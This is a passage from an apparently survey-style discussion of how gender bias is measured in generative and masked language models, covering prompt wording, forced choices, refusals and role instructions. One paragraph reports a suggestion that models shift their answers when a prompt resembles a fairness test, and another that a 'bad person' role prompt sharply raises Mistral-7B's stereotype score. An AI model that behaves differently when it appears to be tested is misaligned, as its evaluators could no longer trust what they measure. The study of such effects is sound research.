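The left-to-right model Qwen2.5-7B wrote about women in 78.6% of its stories with ordinary sampling and in 81.7% when it always chose the most probable word. On WinoBias, by contrast, generative models lean towards men. Recent models may favour "he" in short test sentences and still write mostly about women in stories, so a ranking against BERT would depend on which of the two a researcher measured.

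### How far a prompt moves the result

Rewording a template can reverse the result for a masked model such as RoBERTa, and generative models have the same weakness. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested six of them with prompts about people with certain physical features, such as long hair or a moustache. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. One version asked for the word that comes to mind for a feature, and another asked for the "gendered pronoun". They measured the change between two prompts by

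$$\mathrm{APD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|P_1(g) - P_2(g)\right|$$

where $g$ stands for "he", "she" and "they", and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are their shares under the two prompts. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other pronouns. Most models averaged about 0.5, so half of the pronoun probability moved. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction, though Llama-3.1-8B hardly responded to it.

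Prompts that looked like a test of gender bias consistently made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Gao and Kreiss also added mentions of gender to the prompts of two published benchmarks, which in some cases reversed the direction of the bias. They suggest that models may behave differently when a prompt resembles a fairness test, but stress that this does not require awareness of being tested. The training data may contain different pronouns in texts that discuss gender. All six models had instruction training, so the study can't show how much that training contributes.

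Counting the pronouns a model wrote gave larger shifts than comparing their probabilities. Suppose the probability of "he" falls from 45% to 40% and the probability of "they" rises from 40% to 45%. The distance is only 0.05, but a model that always picks the most probable pronoun switches from "he" to "they" every time. A masked model measured by its probabilities will therefore look steadier than a generative model measured by its choices, even if the underlying probabilities are equally stable.

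Generative models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt is identical. *BiAxisBias* (2026) put 200 statements to each of eight models in five equivalent wordings, and the model's choice changed at least once in 17.1% of cases. On a smaller set, the choice changed in 10.5% of cases across three different wordings and in 6.3% across three repeats of the same wording. More than half of the apparent effect of wording could therefore be sampling variation, which does not affect masked models' probabilities. A model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points depending on the wording. The ranking of the eight models stayed mostly the same, so comparisons among generative models may be safer than their individual scores if all the models get the same prompts.

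The form of the question can matter much more. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, gave 19 chat models existing bias tests in two forms. In the first, each question is about one person or group, such as whether a school should hire Mary. In the second, the model has to choose between two, such as Mary and James. Their gap is the preference for one side minus the preference for the other, so it runs from −1 to 1. In scenarios that offer somebody an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 0 with separate questions and 0.77 in favour of women when it had to choose.

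Those models reasoned step by step before answering. When the researchers asked for an immediate answer, Llama's gap in the forced choice fell to 0.24. On sentences from StereoSet, GPT-OSS-120B's gap fell from 0.65 to 0.00. A gap of 0.65 means that the model chose in the stereotypical direction about 82% of the time. That is well above BERT Base's stereotype score of 57.5 on the same dataset, but the two figures measure different things. The chat model had to judge which association was more unusual, and a model can correctly answer that people would find something unusual without sharing the stereotype. BERT's score is based on which word it would fill in.

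An option not to answer makes the results even harder to compare. On BBQ, a set of questions that lack the information needed for an answer, ten of the chat models declined to choose between 80% and almost 100% of the time. The remaining answers became more balanced in nine of the ten, but there were few of them. On sentences from Reddit, however, Qwen2.5-32B declined 29% of the comparisons, and the gap among its remaining answers rose from 0.74 to 0.83. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that how often a model declines is an unreliable sign of fairness.

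*Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) shows how much a single instruction can change a generative model's score. It presents translated sentence pairs to generative models as a question, and Mistral-7B scored 59.67, close to BERT's 60.5 on the English pairs. Mistral's score rose to 94.46 when the prompt told it to answer as a "bad" person and fell to 22.21 when the prompt told it to answer as a "good" person. The choice of role can therefore make Mistral look better or worse than BERT, which has no equivalent of these instructions.

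### What "less biased than BERT" would require

For the claim that generative models are less biased than BERT, or more biased, these premises would all have to hold:

1. The scores measure the same quantity in both kinds of model.
2. Both kinds work on the same sentences, and other reasonable wordings give the same ranking.
3. The scoring treats neutral answers and the general lead of "he" in the same way.
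4. The models differ in how they predict words, but not in training text, size or chat training.
5. Other models of each kind, and other training runs, give the same ranking.
6. Different measures of bias agree on which kind has less of it.

The fourth premise comes closest to holding in *Seq vs Seq*. The paper also meets the first half of the second premise because it uses the same sentences. The first premise holds only in part, because the scores are related but not identical. The several sizes of each model give some support to the fifth, although new random seeds would be a better test, given how much bias scores differed between copies of BERT. The case study does not compare wordings or other measures of bias.

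The comparison of toxicity filters meets the first and third premises better, because both models assign the same labels to the same comments. It fails the fourth because one model had labelled training data and the other had a prompt. The even split between the two models in its table also contradicts the sixth premise, which the vector tests on BERT and OPT fail as well. The GPT-2 experiment and the study of 28 models can't support a ranking against BERT because they include no masked model.

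Neither general claim therefore has adequate support, but a narrower one does. On one set of Winogender sentences, generative models predicted male pronouns slightly more often, and neutral pronouns less often, than masked models trained on the same text.

A closer comparison would move the gap to the end of the sentence. In "He is a [MASK]" and "She is a [MASK]", both kinds of model predict the profession from the same preceding words, and the ratio between the two probabilities of "doctor" needs no separate prior. The masked model still has two advantages: its input shows that exactly one token is missing, and it may include the full stop. Restricting both models to the same list of one-token professions and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one could reduce these advantages. Running this test on the paired models of *Seq vs Seq*, with several templates and no chat prompt, would meet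 the first four premises much better than any of the studies above.
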